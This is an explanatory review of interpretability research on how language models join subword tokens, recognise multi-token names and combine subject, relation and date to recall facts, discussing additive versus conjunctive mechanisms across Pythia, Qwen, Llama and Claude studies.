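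Of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, "sap" had the highest score in head 7 as an earlier token for "iens", followed by "Al", forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". More generally, head 7's affinities picked out token pairs that are frequent in a large body of web text, scoring 0.88 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 1 scored 0.40, and its largest affinities are between identical tokens, which does not help join different pieces. Two of the position terms, one rising steadily towards the current position and the other wave-shaped, together concentrate attention on the last few tokens.

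The affinity term is itself a joint effect. It multiplies the two tokens' vectors with a weight matrix in between, so the contribution of "sap" to the score depends on whether the present token is "iens". In GPT-2, the pieces of a word can therefore interact in the attention pattern before any neuron has combined them. This does not necessarily conflict with the Llama 2 result, where the attention pattern made almost no difference, because the inputs in that experiment contained only an opening marker and the pieces of one word. With so few positions to attend to, a head's affinity for the right partner can have little effect. It probably matters more in running text, which has many candidates.

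A high affinity determines which earlier piece a head takes information from, but it doesn't complete the word. Kamoda and colleagues say that their analysis explains only part of the process. In particular, it leaves open how the model stops attending to the preceding piece when the current token is already a whole word. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the larger GPT-2 models progress slowly, which also suggests that most of the joining in those models happens well after the first layer.

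In most transformers, each layer runs attention first and passes the result to the MLP, so the first MLP can already combine two tokens. Pythia instead uses parallel attention, in which a layer's attention heads and MLP receive the same input. Gurnee and colleagues note that Pythia's first MLP therefore receives information only about the current token and can't detect sequences. They left it out of the phrase analysis, and their examples for all 21 phrases come from the next three layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. Any count of token conjunctions in such a model has to start at the second layer. Llama 2 doesn't have this restriction, but its first layer still doesn't move information from a word's first piece to its last, although removing that layer's MLP does harm the result.

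### Words that have no token of their own

Comparing with a whole-word token makes the Llama 2 experiments precise, but it also limits them to words that have one. These are mostly common words, which the model normally doesn't need to assemble. Rare words, technical terms and many proper names are always split into pieces, and Busigin and Pinter say their method can't tell whether the same two stages handle those.

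Results for naturally split words are less consistent. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) tried to decode the full word from the hidden state of its last token at each layer. In most cases this worked after three to five layers, though some words needed as many as 15. It failed at every layer for 23% of multi-token words. The model may store those words in a form the method can't decode, or it may never join their tokens into one representation, with later layers using the separate pieces instead.

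## Recognising names made of several tokens

Most people's names span several tokens, and a single token usually doesn't identify the person. "Michael" begins thousands of names, and "Jordan" is a country as well as a surname, so neither token alone tells a model which facts it needs to continue a sentence about Michael Jordan. The usual argument is therefore that a model must combine the tokens of a name with something like an AND before it can recall anything about the person.

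A model can't recognise names just by adding a score for the first name to a score for the surname, because the parallelogram constraint applies to a whole model as well as to one neuron. If it scored names this way for their association with basketball, it couldn't give high scores to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who played the sport, without also giving a high score to at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

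### When one token is enough

The argument depends on the recombined names. If no Michael Duncan appears in the text a model sees, wrongly predicting that he plays basketball does not hurt its performance, so a sum may be good enough for the people who do appear. The sum fails for those people only when their names form a closed loop. Suppose Adam Smith and John Brown played basketball, while Adam Brown and John Smith played baseball. The basketball scores of the first two would have to be positive and those of the other two negative, which is impossible because both pairs have the same total. A sum can fit any three of the four.

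A sum can fit any set of two-token names without such a loop, including any set where everyone has a different surname. Loops must appear once there are as many people as distinct name tokens, and with several facts to recall about each person, some loops will contain facts that a sum cannot fit. So the argument is strong for all the facts a large model stores about people, but much weaker for a short list of athletes.

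Single tokens also carry information. *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studies how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. It reports that a classifier that sees only the last token of a name predicts the sport better than uninformed guessing. The cultural origin of a name may help too. Some long names seem to identify the person before the last token, since the attention head that reads out the sport sometimes looks at the second-to-last token. The team calls this kind of task memorisation with rules of thumb, because the rules help a model but it still has to memorise what they don't cover.

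### Reducing the lookup to five layers

The team tested the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. Each prompt gave Tiger Woods and golf as an example, then ended with a phrase like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team chose the 1,500 from several thousand athletes by keeping those for whom the model gave the correct sport more than half of the probability. Google DeepMind notes that this selection favours lucky guesses. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, it would be right about 333 times. The 50% threshold is meant to limit this.

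The team then removed parts of the model to find which ones were necessary for a correct answer. Layers are numbered from zero here too. One attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name. A fixed linear classifier built from that head's weights could replace everything from that layer on, with accuracy falling only from 100% to 98%. The same classifier reached about 90% when applied after layer 6. Removing the sentence around the name or all attention from layer 2 onwards had little effect on accuracy, but removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely reduced it. With both the sentence and the later attention removed, accuracy was 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% with more layers included. The first two layers therefore bring the tokens of the name together, and the MLPs after them find the sport.

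For two-token names, the team also fixed the attention patterns. The input to layer 2 is then exactly the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 map this sum to the correct sport for 86% of athletes in a filtered dataset.

This makes the reduced model a good place to look for a conjunction. The tokens enter as a sum and attention can no longer multiply them together, so any joint effect must arise in five MLP layers, which have about 50,000 neurons in total. The reduced model gets some athletes wrong, though, and those cases may depend on something the team removed.

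### Looking for the AND

The simplest proposal was that many neurons each compute an AND of a person's first and last names in a single step and output all the model's stored information about that person. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this idea, and all three failed.

If every neuron works directly from the tokens, the five layers shouldn't need each other's output. But when the team cut the paths between pairs of layers, by replacing what one passed to the other with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for paths starting at layer 2. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because layer 2 might just transform the token vectors in some fixed way that later layers depend on, such as doubling the surname's vector.

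If particular neurons recognise a person's name, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about that person. The researchers collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, such as his college state, his team and his shirt number, and replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between his draft year and the year of an Olympics he played in, possibly because both answers are years.

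The most direct test measured the interaction term, which the team calls the non-linear excess, using other Michaels and other Jordans as the cases where only one input is present. For neurons that write directly to the head in layer 16, the team separated the part of this term produced by the neuron's own activation function from the part already present in its input. The neuron's own part was about 23% of the total at the median. Most of the joint effect came from earlier layers, so these neurons were largely passing on an AND computed there. The researchers warn that the experiment takes differences of differences and involved many subjective choices, though they found the result robust to those choices.

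A two-stage proposal that the team named hash and lookup fits that result better. A hash function produces random-looking outputs, so similar inputs no longer give similar outputs. The early layers would hash names, making "Michael Jordan" as different from "Michael Smith" as from any other name. Later neurons could then respond to a whole list of basketball players without also responding to Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan, avoiding the parallelogram constraint.

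Google DeepMind tested the first stage by swapping names. If a layer only adds separate contributions from the first and last names, its output for "Michael Jordan" plus its output for "Tim Duncan" equals the sum of its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". On a scale from 0% (the sums are equal) to 100% (the equality fails completely), most MLP outputs scored 60% to 70%. The residual stream rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. It changes more slowly because it still carries the original sum of token vectors along with the layers' outputs.

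The pure form of the proposal, in which the early layers only scramble names, still fails. If it were true, those layers would contain no trace of the sport and would treat real and invented names alike. But a classifier trained to predict the sport from the residual stream improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with one larger step between layers 4 and 5. Real names also produced larger MLP outputs than names invented by recombining the athletes' first names and surnames. The researchers suspect that a partial version is true, with some scrambling, some early knowledge of the sport and later reinforcement, but they admit that this is very hard to disprove.

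They did find one neuron with an interpretable role, in layer 5. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it was more active on the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already there, but it still distinguished the players 83% of the time after the team removed that signal from its input. It also fired on seemingly unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links".

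To check whether the neuron uses information specific to each athlete, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be built from the vectors of the roughly 1,500 others. The neuron still did somewhat better than chance, at about 60%. But if each baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, 1,500 noisy samples may not capture the shared direction exactly, so some of it could survive the subtraction. The result therefore doesn't distinguish a neuron that looks up individuals from one that amplifies a common signal.

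### Why the steps may be unreadable

The Google DeepMind researchers consider their attempt to reverse-engineer the five layers mostly a failure, and they offer a reason. In pure memorisation, knowing one answer doesn't help with the next. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for example, gives very little information about where Donovan Mitchell plays, so there is no useful general property for an intermediate step to represent. "First name is George" is still represented after all five layers, but it doesn't determine the sport. The other intermediate features are arbitrary mixtures of individuals, such as a neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Each such neuron acts as a lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of thousands of them.

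The team compares this with an ensemble of weak classifiers, each slightly better than chance, that are accurate when added together. A neuron can contribute additively to the answer while its own activation depends on the first name and surname jointly, rather than on a sum of cues from each token. The results of the swap test suggest that many neurons work this way.

The team proposes that early layers turn a name into one vector at its last token, a "multi-token embedding", much as a model's vocabulary table turns a single token into a vector. Later layers then read off attributes by linear projection. In support of this, the sport can be read fairly accurately from the name alone, with no sentence around it. The proposal doesn't explain how the early layers compute the vector, and the researchers recommend treating that step as a black box. This is a serious concession for a linear circuit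 account, because the AND is computed in that step.

### Single neurons for single entities

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, April 2026) reported something much simpler. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", an old idea in neuroscience that one neuron might stand for one person. The researchers searched Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for a single neuron for each of 200 popular people, places, films and organisations from PopQA, a set of questions built on Wikidata.

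For each entity, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They compared each activation with the neuron's usual level on 399 general prompts, then ranked the neurons by a score that is higher for strong responses and lower for responses that vary between prompts. They took the top neuron as the candidate "entity cell". For 99% of the entities, this neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers, although the ranking did not favour early layers.

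Yona and colleagues tested each cell by multiplying its activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, the intervention substantially reduced recall about the cell's own entity without destabilising the model. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells are necessary for this recall, but the intervention is harsher than switching a cell off because it reverses the cell's usual output. That could push the model away from Obama even if other neurons would have been enough to identify him.

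Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with the letter X, set the model's internal vector at X to an average over entities, and then raised the activation of the named entity's neuron. They tested the 109 questions where the right answer was among the model's top five predictions when the name was present. The answer returned to the top five in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they used the average alone and 1.8% when they raised another entity's neuron. One neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and adding more neurons worked for only one further entity. However, they chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, from factors between 1 and 200, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the result.

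The effect is much weaker elsewhere. The table uses a stricter test of success. With up to five cells switched on, the answer must regain at least 30% of its normal probability and clearly beat both controls.

| Model | Cells passing the suppression test (of 200) | Entities recovered by switching cells on | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
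| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

Yona and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain Qwen's lead. They also find that coverage is better for popular entities. A plausible reason is that reserving a neuron for one entity is useful only if the entity appears often, so rarer ones have to share neurons. Since all 200 entities are popular, coverage is presumably lower for an average name.

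### Whether the cells compute an AND

An entity cell isn't necessarily a conjunction, and the list of cells gives mixed evidence. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top cell, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In these cases the neuron seems to respond to the last word whatever comes before it. But Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, and New Mexico's passes the suppression test, as one would expect if the first word mattered.

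People's names are the best cases to examine. Of the 48 people in the set, 26 have a neuron that passes the test. These include 11 of the 16 people known by one word, such as Rumi and Thor, and 15 of the 32 with longer names. The samples are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that single neurons are less reliable when a name has several parts to join.

The cell for Obama also stays the top cell under most misspellings and rephrasings of his name, and the cell for the FBI responds to both the acronym and the full name. This resembles an OR across different ways of writing a name. It doesn't show whether the Obama cell needs both "Barack" and "Obama". Testing that would require measuring the cell on "Barack" with a different surname and on "Obama" with a different first name.

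Switching on an entity cell also can't show where the AND is computed, because restoring an output bypasses whatever normally produces it, as with the made-up "Nobel Peace" neuron. An entity cell in layer 2 may compute the AND itself or read one that layers 0 and 1 have already computed.

### Recognising that a name is familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models that signal whether the model knows anything about a named entity, which is a simpler fact than a person's sport or spouse. They asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if a model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features that were active on the last token of names in one group but not the other.

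The best features worked across all four types of entity, and in the 2-billion-parameter model the separation between known and unknown entities peaked around layer 9. In the paper's examples, the "known" feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan". The film *12 Angry Men* counts as known and "20 Angry Men" as unknown, although the final words are identical. The player "Wilson Brown" also counts as unknown, although both words are common.

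A sum of each token's familiarity would have trouble producing this, because "Wilson" and "Brown" would each add familiarity and make the name seem well known. In the swap test, a perfect signal for known names would give 1 + 1 for the real pairs and 0 + 0 for the recombined ones, so the interaction would be as large as possible. But Ferrando and colleagues didn't build their unknown entities by recombining known ones, and obscure entities may contain rarer tokens. The recombined athletes in Pythia control for this better, because every token in an invented name also occurs in a real one.

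On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the smaller model refuse almost every time, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature can make the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown. The "unknown" feature works partly by suppressing the attention heads that retrieve attributes from the name. Google DeepMind found something similar in Pythia, where the MLP in layer 1 had little to do with which sport an athlete plays but seemed to influence whether later heads retrieved a sport at all. Recognising a name and looking up facts about its bearer therefore seem to be partly separate computations, and both need more than one token.

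### One unit, many units or a sum of cues

A pure sum of cues from each token is the easiest of the three possibilities to reject. The layers that look up an athlete's sport fail the swap test by a wide margin, and the neurons that pass the sport on receive inputs with a strong positive interaction. Single tokens do carry cues that help the model recognise some names.

Whether a model recognises a name with one neuron or many depends on the model and on how famous the entity is. Fame alone isn't sufficient, since different neurons in Pythia carried different facts about Michael Jordan, who is as famous as anyone in Qwen's list. In Qwen2.5, one neuron can stand in for the whole name for roughly half of the entities on which Yona and colleagues could test it, while in Llama and Mistral this hardly ever works. The better default is to assume that a name is recognised by a conjunction spread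 over many neurons and several layers, with a dedicated neuron as the exception. However, the Pythia study replaced a neuron's activation with its average, a mild change that neighbouring neurons might compensate for, while Yona and colleagues made a stronger change by multiplying the activation by −3.

Applying the swap test to Qwen's entity cells would show whether those neurons combine the names or receive them already combined. Applying it to Pythia's logits for the three sports would show how much the answer itself, rather than the activity of the layers that produce it, depends on the combination of the two names.

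## Recalling a fact from a subject and a relation

Once a model has recognised a name, it still has to pick out one fact about the thing it names. To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", it needs both the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation ("is in the country of"). But it could reach the answer by adding two separate effects, and Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) argue in *Summing Up The Facts* that models mostly do this.

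### The additive account

They used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which Google DeepMind had also used in its study of athletes, and wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits. For each prompt they listed two sets of tokens: other things associated with the subject, and other possible answers to the relation. For a prompt asking which country the Colosseum is in, the first set might include "Rome" and "ruins", and the second would contain other countries. The right answer is both associated with the subject and a possible answer to the relation.

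Chughtai and colleagues mainly used direct logit attribution, which computes how much each head and each MLP layer adds to the logit of every token. Because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, they could split a head's contribution into the part from the subject's tokens and the part from the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

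Subject heads raise the scores of words associated with the subject, regardless of the relation in the prompt. One of them raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Another, which usually raises an athlete's sport, raises "fight" for the Colosseum. Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind and depend little on the subject. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the strongest one put "soccer", "tennis" and "football" well above "basketball", which came 31st. The MLP layers at the last position have a similar effect, and for the Eiffel Tower's country they favoured Niger and Burkina Faso.

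| | What it raises | Share of the right answer's logit | Rise in loss when removed, "is in the country of" | Rise in loss when removed, "plays the sport of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Things associated with the subject | 18% | 250% | 17% |
| Relation heads | Many possible answers to the relation | 24% | 710% | 254% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% | 375% | 346% |
| MLP layers at the last position | Many possible answers to the relation | 30% | 207% | 483% |

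The shares are calculated over the whole dataset and leave out a few components that lower the right answer's logit. The losses come from cutting only the direct path from each group to the logits, so that later layers could not compensate.

Chughtai and colleagues call a model additive if several components independently boost the right answer, those components differ in which other tokens they boost, and their sum favours the right answer even when a single component favours something else.

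### Why the right answer wins

The following logits are invented. The subject raises the logits of Italy, Rome and gladiators, and the relation raises the logits of Italy, France and Spain. For simplicity, these five are the only candidates.

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
| France | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.04 |
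| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.04 |
| gladiators | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |

The subject alone favours Rome, and the relation alone favours three countries equally. Italy wins because it is the only candidate whose logit both inputs raise. Its logit is 6 with both inputs, 3 with either one and 0 with neither, so the interaction term is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. As with the additive logits in the first section, a researcher who measured probabilities or only checked whether Italy ranked first would mistake this sum for an AND.

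Chughtai and colleagues make the same point with a model that has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the answer is "true" if the total exceeds 1.5. The AND neuron from the first section uses the same numbers, but its threshold applies inside the network, while here the threshold applies at the final choice of a token.

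The model's actual outputs are consistent with such a sum. For the Colosseum's country, "Italy" had the highest logit, "Albania" the second highest and "Rome" the third. For Stephen Hawking's university, the top four were Cambridge, Edinburgh, Manchester and Oxford. It is not obvious why a network that looked up the exact subject-relation pair would rank Albania so high.

### Components that add and inputs that may not

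The question here is whether each component's contribution to the logits depends on only the subject, only the relation, or both. The definition doesn't answer this because it is about components, not inputs. Components' contributions to the logits add in any transformer, even one in which a single neuron fires only for the Colosseum together with "country".

There is direct evidence that relation heads respond to the relation alone. Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject and inserted them into a prompt about another. Performance did not change on average for sports, and the logit difference fell slightly for countries. Subject heads that raise "basketball" for any question about Michael Jordan also respond to only one input. Together, the two groups supply 42% of the correct answer's logit. The evidence on the MLP layers is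 mixed, because their output did depend on the subject for some relations, and the paper doesn't explain why. The removal experiments don't settle whether the model computes an AND of subject and relation, since removing one input of an AND would also raise the loss. An interaction term over two subjects and two relations would be a better test, but Chughtai and colleagues didn't compute one.

A joint step could most easily go unnoticed in the mixed heads. A mixed head takes the right answer from the subject's tokens and a range of answers from the relation's tokens, and it often favours the right answer within that range because earlier heads have already copied information about the subject to the relation's tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked that copying, the right answer's rank among the tokens the head raised from the relation fell in 11 of 18 cases, rose in 3 and stayed the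 same in 4. In one head, "Italy" fell from first place to 78th.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, one head attends only to the relation's words, yet it raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Blocking the copying of subject information to the relation's words made the head raise the same set of sports for every player. Attributing the head's effect to the tokens it attends to therefore credits the relation with an effect that also needs the subject, so the copying changes how the head should be classified.

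Copying information between positions does not by itself compute a conjunction. If an earlier head copies the player's sport to the word "sport" and a later head reads it there, the support from the subject and the support from the relation can still combine by addition. The copying is a conjunctive step if it happens only because the word is "sport".

### Attention that selects what to read

Attention can produce that dependence. A head's contribution from a position is its attention weight there multiplied by what it reads from that position, and the relation can control the attention weight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head would add 4 to the logit of "Italy" at full attention to "Colosseum". It attends with weight 0.9 if the prompt asks for a country and 0.1 otherwise, so it contributes 3.6 when the prompt asks for the Colosseum's country and 0.4 when it asks for something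 else about the Colosseum. If the head adds nothing to "Italy" for other subjects, the interaction term is 3.6 − 0.4 − 0 + 0 = 3.2. Direct logit attribution on the original prompt would assign all 3.6 to the subject, and the head would count as a subject head.

Chughtai and colleagues found a head of this type, which attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. But they found only a handful of instances, all involving countries, and considered the mechanism relatively unimportant. Other subject heads' attention to the subject varied between relations in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

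Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to tell which of five relations a sentence expressed. The probes used activations from just before the model named the object. Probes on the separate outputs of the attention heads were right about 90% of the time. Probes given only the part of those outputs that came from the subject's last token were right about 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

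So what the heads take from the subject does carry information about the relation, but there are three possible explanations. The attention weights may depend on the relation, which would be a joint step. The kind of subject may indicate the relation, since people ask different questions about films and footballers. Or the relation may already have reached the subject's position. This can't happen in "The Colosseum is in the country of", because the relation comes after the subject and attention only reads from earlier positions. It can happen in Popovič and Färber's setup, where the prompt first gave the whole sentence with the names blanked out, so the model had already processed the relation when it wrote the subject's name.

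### A separate signal for the relation

An additive account needs a relation signal that works for any subject, and there is good evidence that models have one. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked the MLP neurons of two Llama 2 models by how well their activations distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about others. For each of 12 relations, they set the top 3,000 neurons to zero and tested the model on new facts whose subjects and answers were not used in the ranking. Accuracy fell notably for most relations, while setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference.

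Accuracy fell to zero in only one case. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that a relation's neurons matter more for some of its facts than for others. A purely additive model would give the same result. If the relation's support for the right answer fell by a fixed amount, the model would get facts wrong where that answer had only a narrow lead and still get the rest right. Accuracy shows only whether the right answer still leads, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

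Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, took the activation at the last token of a prompt about the language of Japan and inserted it into a prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layers of four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, the model usually answered "French", which combines the first prompt's relation with the second prompt's subject. At the best layer for each model, this happened in 79% to 86% of cases, and the model gave the first prompt's own answer, "Japanese", in at most 11%.

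The same kind of patch could transfer the subject's answer only 10 to 16 layers later. Before then, the information about the subject hadn't reached the last position. It was already present at the subject's own token, where replacing the activation in the early layers changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases.

Because the relation is already present when later heads read the subject, those heads could use the relation to select what to extract, which would be a joint step. But the additive account also predicts "French", because the inserted activation would raise the scores of languages in general, later heads would add whatever they associate with France, and "French" is in both sets. Agarwal's experiment separates the relation from the subject but doesn't show how the two combine.

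### Relations that share their answers

The sum in the Colosseum example works because only one country is strongly associated with the Colosseum. It works less well when a subject is associated with two answers of the same kind. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. Both cities are associated with Jack, and both are possible birthplaces.

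No sum can get all four facts right, for the same reason that a sum of first names and surnames failed in the previous section. Boston would have to score higher than New York for Jack's birthplace and Alice's workplace, but lower for Jack's workplace and Alice's birthplace. Each pair combines the same two people and the same two relations, so in a sum, Boston's total lead over New York has to be the same for both pairs.

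Huang and colleagues build an MLP layer by hand that handles such cases. It has one neuron for each pair of person and city. The neuron adds 1 if the person is present and 1 if the prompt contains a relation that links the two, then squares the total. For Jack's birthplace, the neuron for Jack and Boston gets 2 and outputs 4. New York gets 1 from the neuron for Jack and New York, because Jack is present, and 1 from the neuron for Alice and New York, because Alice was born there. Boston therefore scores 4 and New York 2. Without the squaring, both would score 2.

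Such a layer needs many neurons, but a joint step can also be small. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts in which all relations shared one set of answers. The trained models represented each subject approximately as a sum of its answers, one for each relation, and the MLP selected the answer for the relation in the prompt. A neuron can do this by computing an AND of the relation and a piece of the subject's vector. Let x be a component of one answer's code, with a value of 0 or 1, and let r be 1 if the prompt asks for that answer's relation and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(x + r − 1) outputs x when r is 1 and 0 when r is 0.

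Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the MLP selects facts rather than storing them by freezing it and giving the subjects new vectors for a new set of facts. The frozen MLP worked on those facts without retraining. In their construction, the width of the MLP grows with the number of relations but only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. In a large model, this kind of conjunction could occupy few neurons while nearly everything around it looked additive. However, the models they tested are tiny and the facts are artificial.

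The prompts used to support the additive account rarely include cases where a sum would fail. They cover the country, city and continent of landmarks, and the sport, league and country of athletes. A given subject's answers are nearly always of different kinds, so adding the subject's and relation's contributions is enough to pick out the right one.

### Dates as a third input

Facts that change over time do pose the problem. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several right answers, all of them football clubs, unless the prompt gives a year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used only cases where a model answered correctly for at least two years that have different answers.

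The year reaches the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the subject's tokens attend to the year, and the last position later attends to the subject. From the middle layers onward, the last position also attends to the year directly. Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year from every later position except the ones they chose, so they could test the model with both routes open, either one alone, or neither. In each condition they measured a margin, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the right answer for another year. A condition's gain was its margin minus the margin with both routes closed. The gain with both routes open, minus the sum of the gains from each route alone, equals the interaction term, measured on logits.

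The separate gains from the subject route and the direct route summed to within 5% of their joint gain in Llama, Qwen and Ministral, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a DeepSeek model, the sum fell 7% short, which was significant. The sum differed more from the joint gain on individual prompts. The median size of the difference was 0.05 to 0.07, depending on the model, while the median joint gain was 0.34 to 0.81. Weakening the subject route did not strengthen the direct route. Together, the two routes produced 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, and the rest depended on other positions reading the year.

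The subject route's share of the summed gains varied between relations in a similar way across the models. It was 64% to 75% for political and other positions held, and 20% to 46% for membership of a sports team.

This is the most careful test of additivity in factual recall so far, but the two quantities that add both come from the same input, the year. This doesn't show that the year's contribution adds to the subject's, or the subject's to the relation's, and other experiments by Niwa and colleagues suggest that neither pair adds.

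One of them tested whether a year changes every subject's vector in the same way, by adding the average change estimated from other subjects to the vector of the subject in question. The real vector for the right year recovered 24% to 38% of the logit difference between the two answers, while the average change recovered at most 10%. Most of the effect therefore depends on the particular combination of subject and year. The direct route also seems to need a further step, because the information the last position reads from the year barely changed the logits until the MLP layers there had processed it. Those layers contributed a recovery of 37% to 49% of the logit difference.

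Niwa and colleagues also found that changing the relation altered which heads read the subject far more than changing the year did, at every layer of all four models. They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation and removed what those heads took from the subject. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, while removing contributions of similar size from other heads in the same layers changed it in 8% to 12%. The match in size can only be approximate, because the comparison heads had to come from those left over after the selection, and removing a head's contribution doesn't isolate the part that depends on the relation. Even so, the heads that matter most for these answers are ones whose attention to the subject depends strongly on the relation, so selective reading is much more important than the few instances in the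 smaller Pythia model suggested.

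## Two-step questions and digit sums

In a two-step question, the answer to the first step is the subject of the second. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also use a learned association between Dallas and Austin without recalling Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, arrives at "Austin". The graphs rely on a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to all later MLP layers.

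### The graph for Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features by looking at text that activates them, then grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, the Dallas features activate a Texas group, and the features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the names of capitals more likely as outputs. Both groups feed a "say Austin" group, which makes the answer more likely. Another path runs from the Dallas features to Austin without passing through the Texas group. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a shortcut in this example.

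Most of these steps have one main input. Dallas is in Texas whatever the prompt asks, and the word "capital" means the answer should be a capital, whichever state is involved. A conjunction of state and relation could arise only where the two branches meet, at the "say Austin" features and the logits.

A sum would also be enough here, as it was for the Colosseum's country. Texas could make several Texan cities more likely and "say a capital" could do the same for many capitals, and only Austin is in both sets. A sum fails on crossed facts, such as Jack's and Alice's swapped cities, but these can't occur here because no city belongs to two states. The shortcut could also be a sum, with Dallas in place of Texas. The task therefore doesn't require an AND, and any evidence for one has to come from the features.

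### Suppressing and swapping groups of features

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the model itself, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed the Texas features. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

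These results are evidence for two separate branches, but a sum of the two would produce the same changes in the answer. When the support for Texan cities is removed, the support for capitals remains, so the model answers with another capital.

The "say Austin" features look more like a conjunction because they weaken when either branch is suppressed, but setting an input to a negative value can make an adder look like an AND. The adder neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. Removing x1 lowers its output to 1, while setting x1 to −1 lowers it to 0. The AND neuron outputs 0 in both cases. Telling them apart would require measuring the interaction term for the "say Austin" features with each branch either absent or at its normal strength.

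The swap experiment is the best evidence for the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same question about Oakland and found features for California and Sacramento in it. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A model that relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin". Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked in some cases, but it took a stronger intervention.

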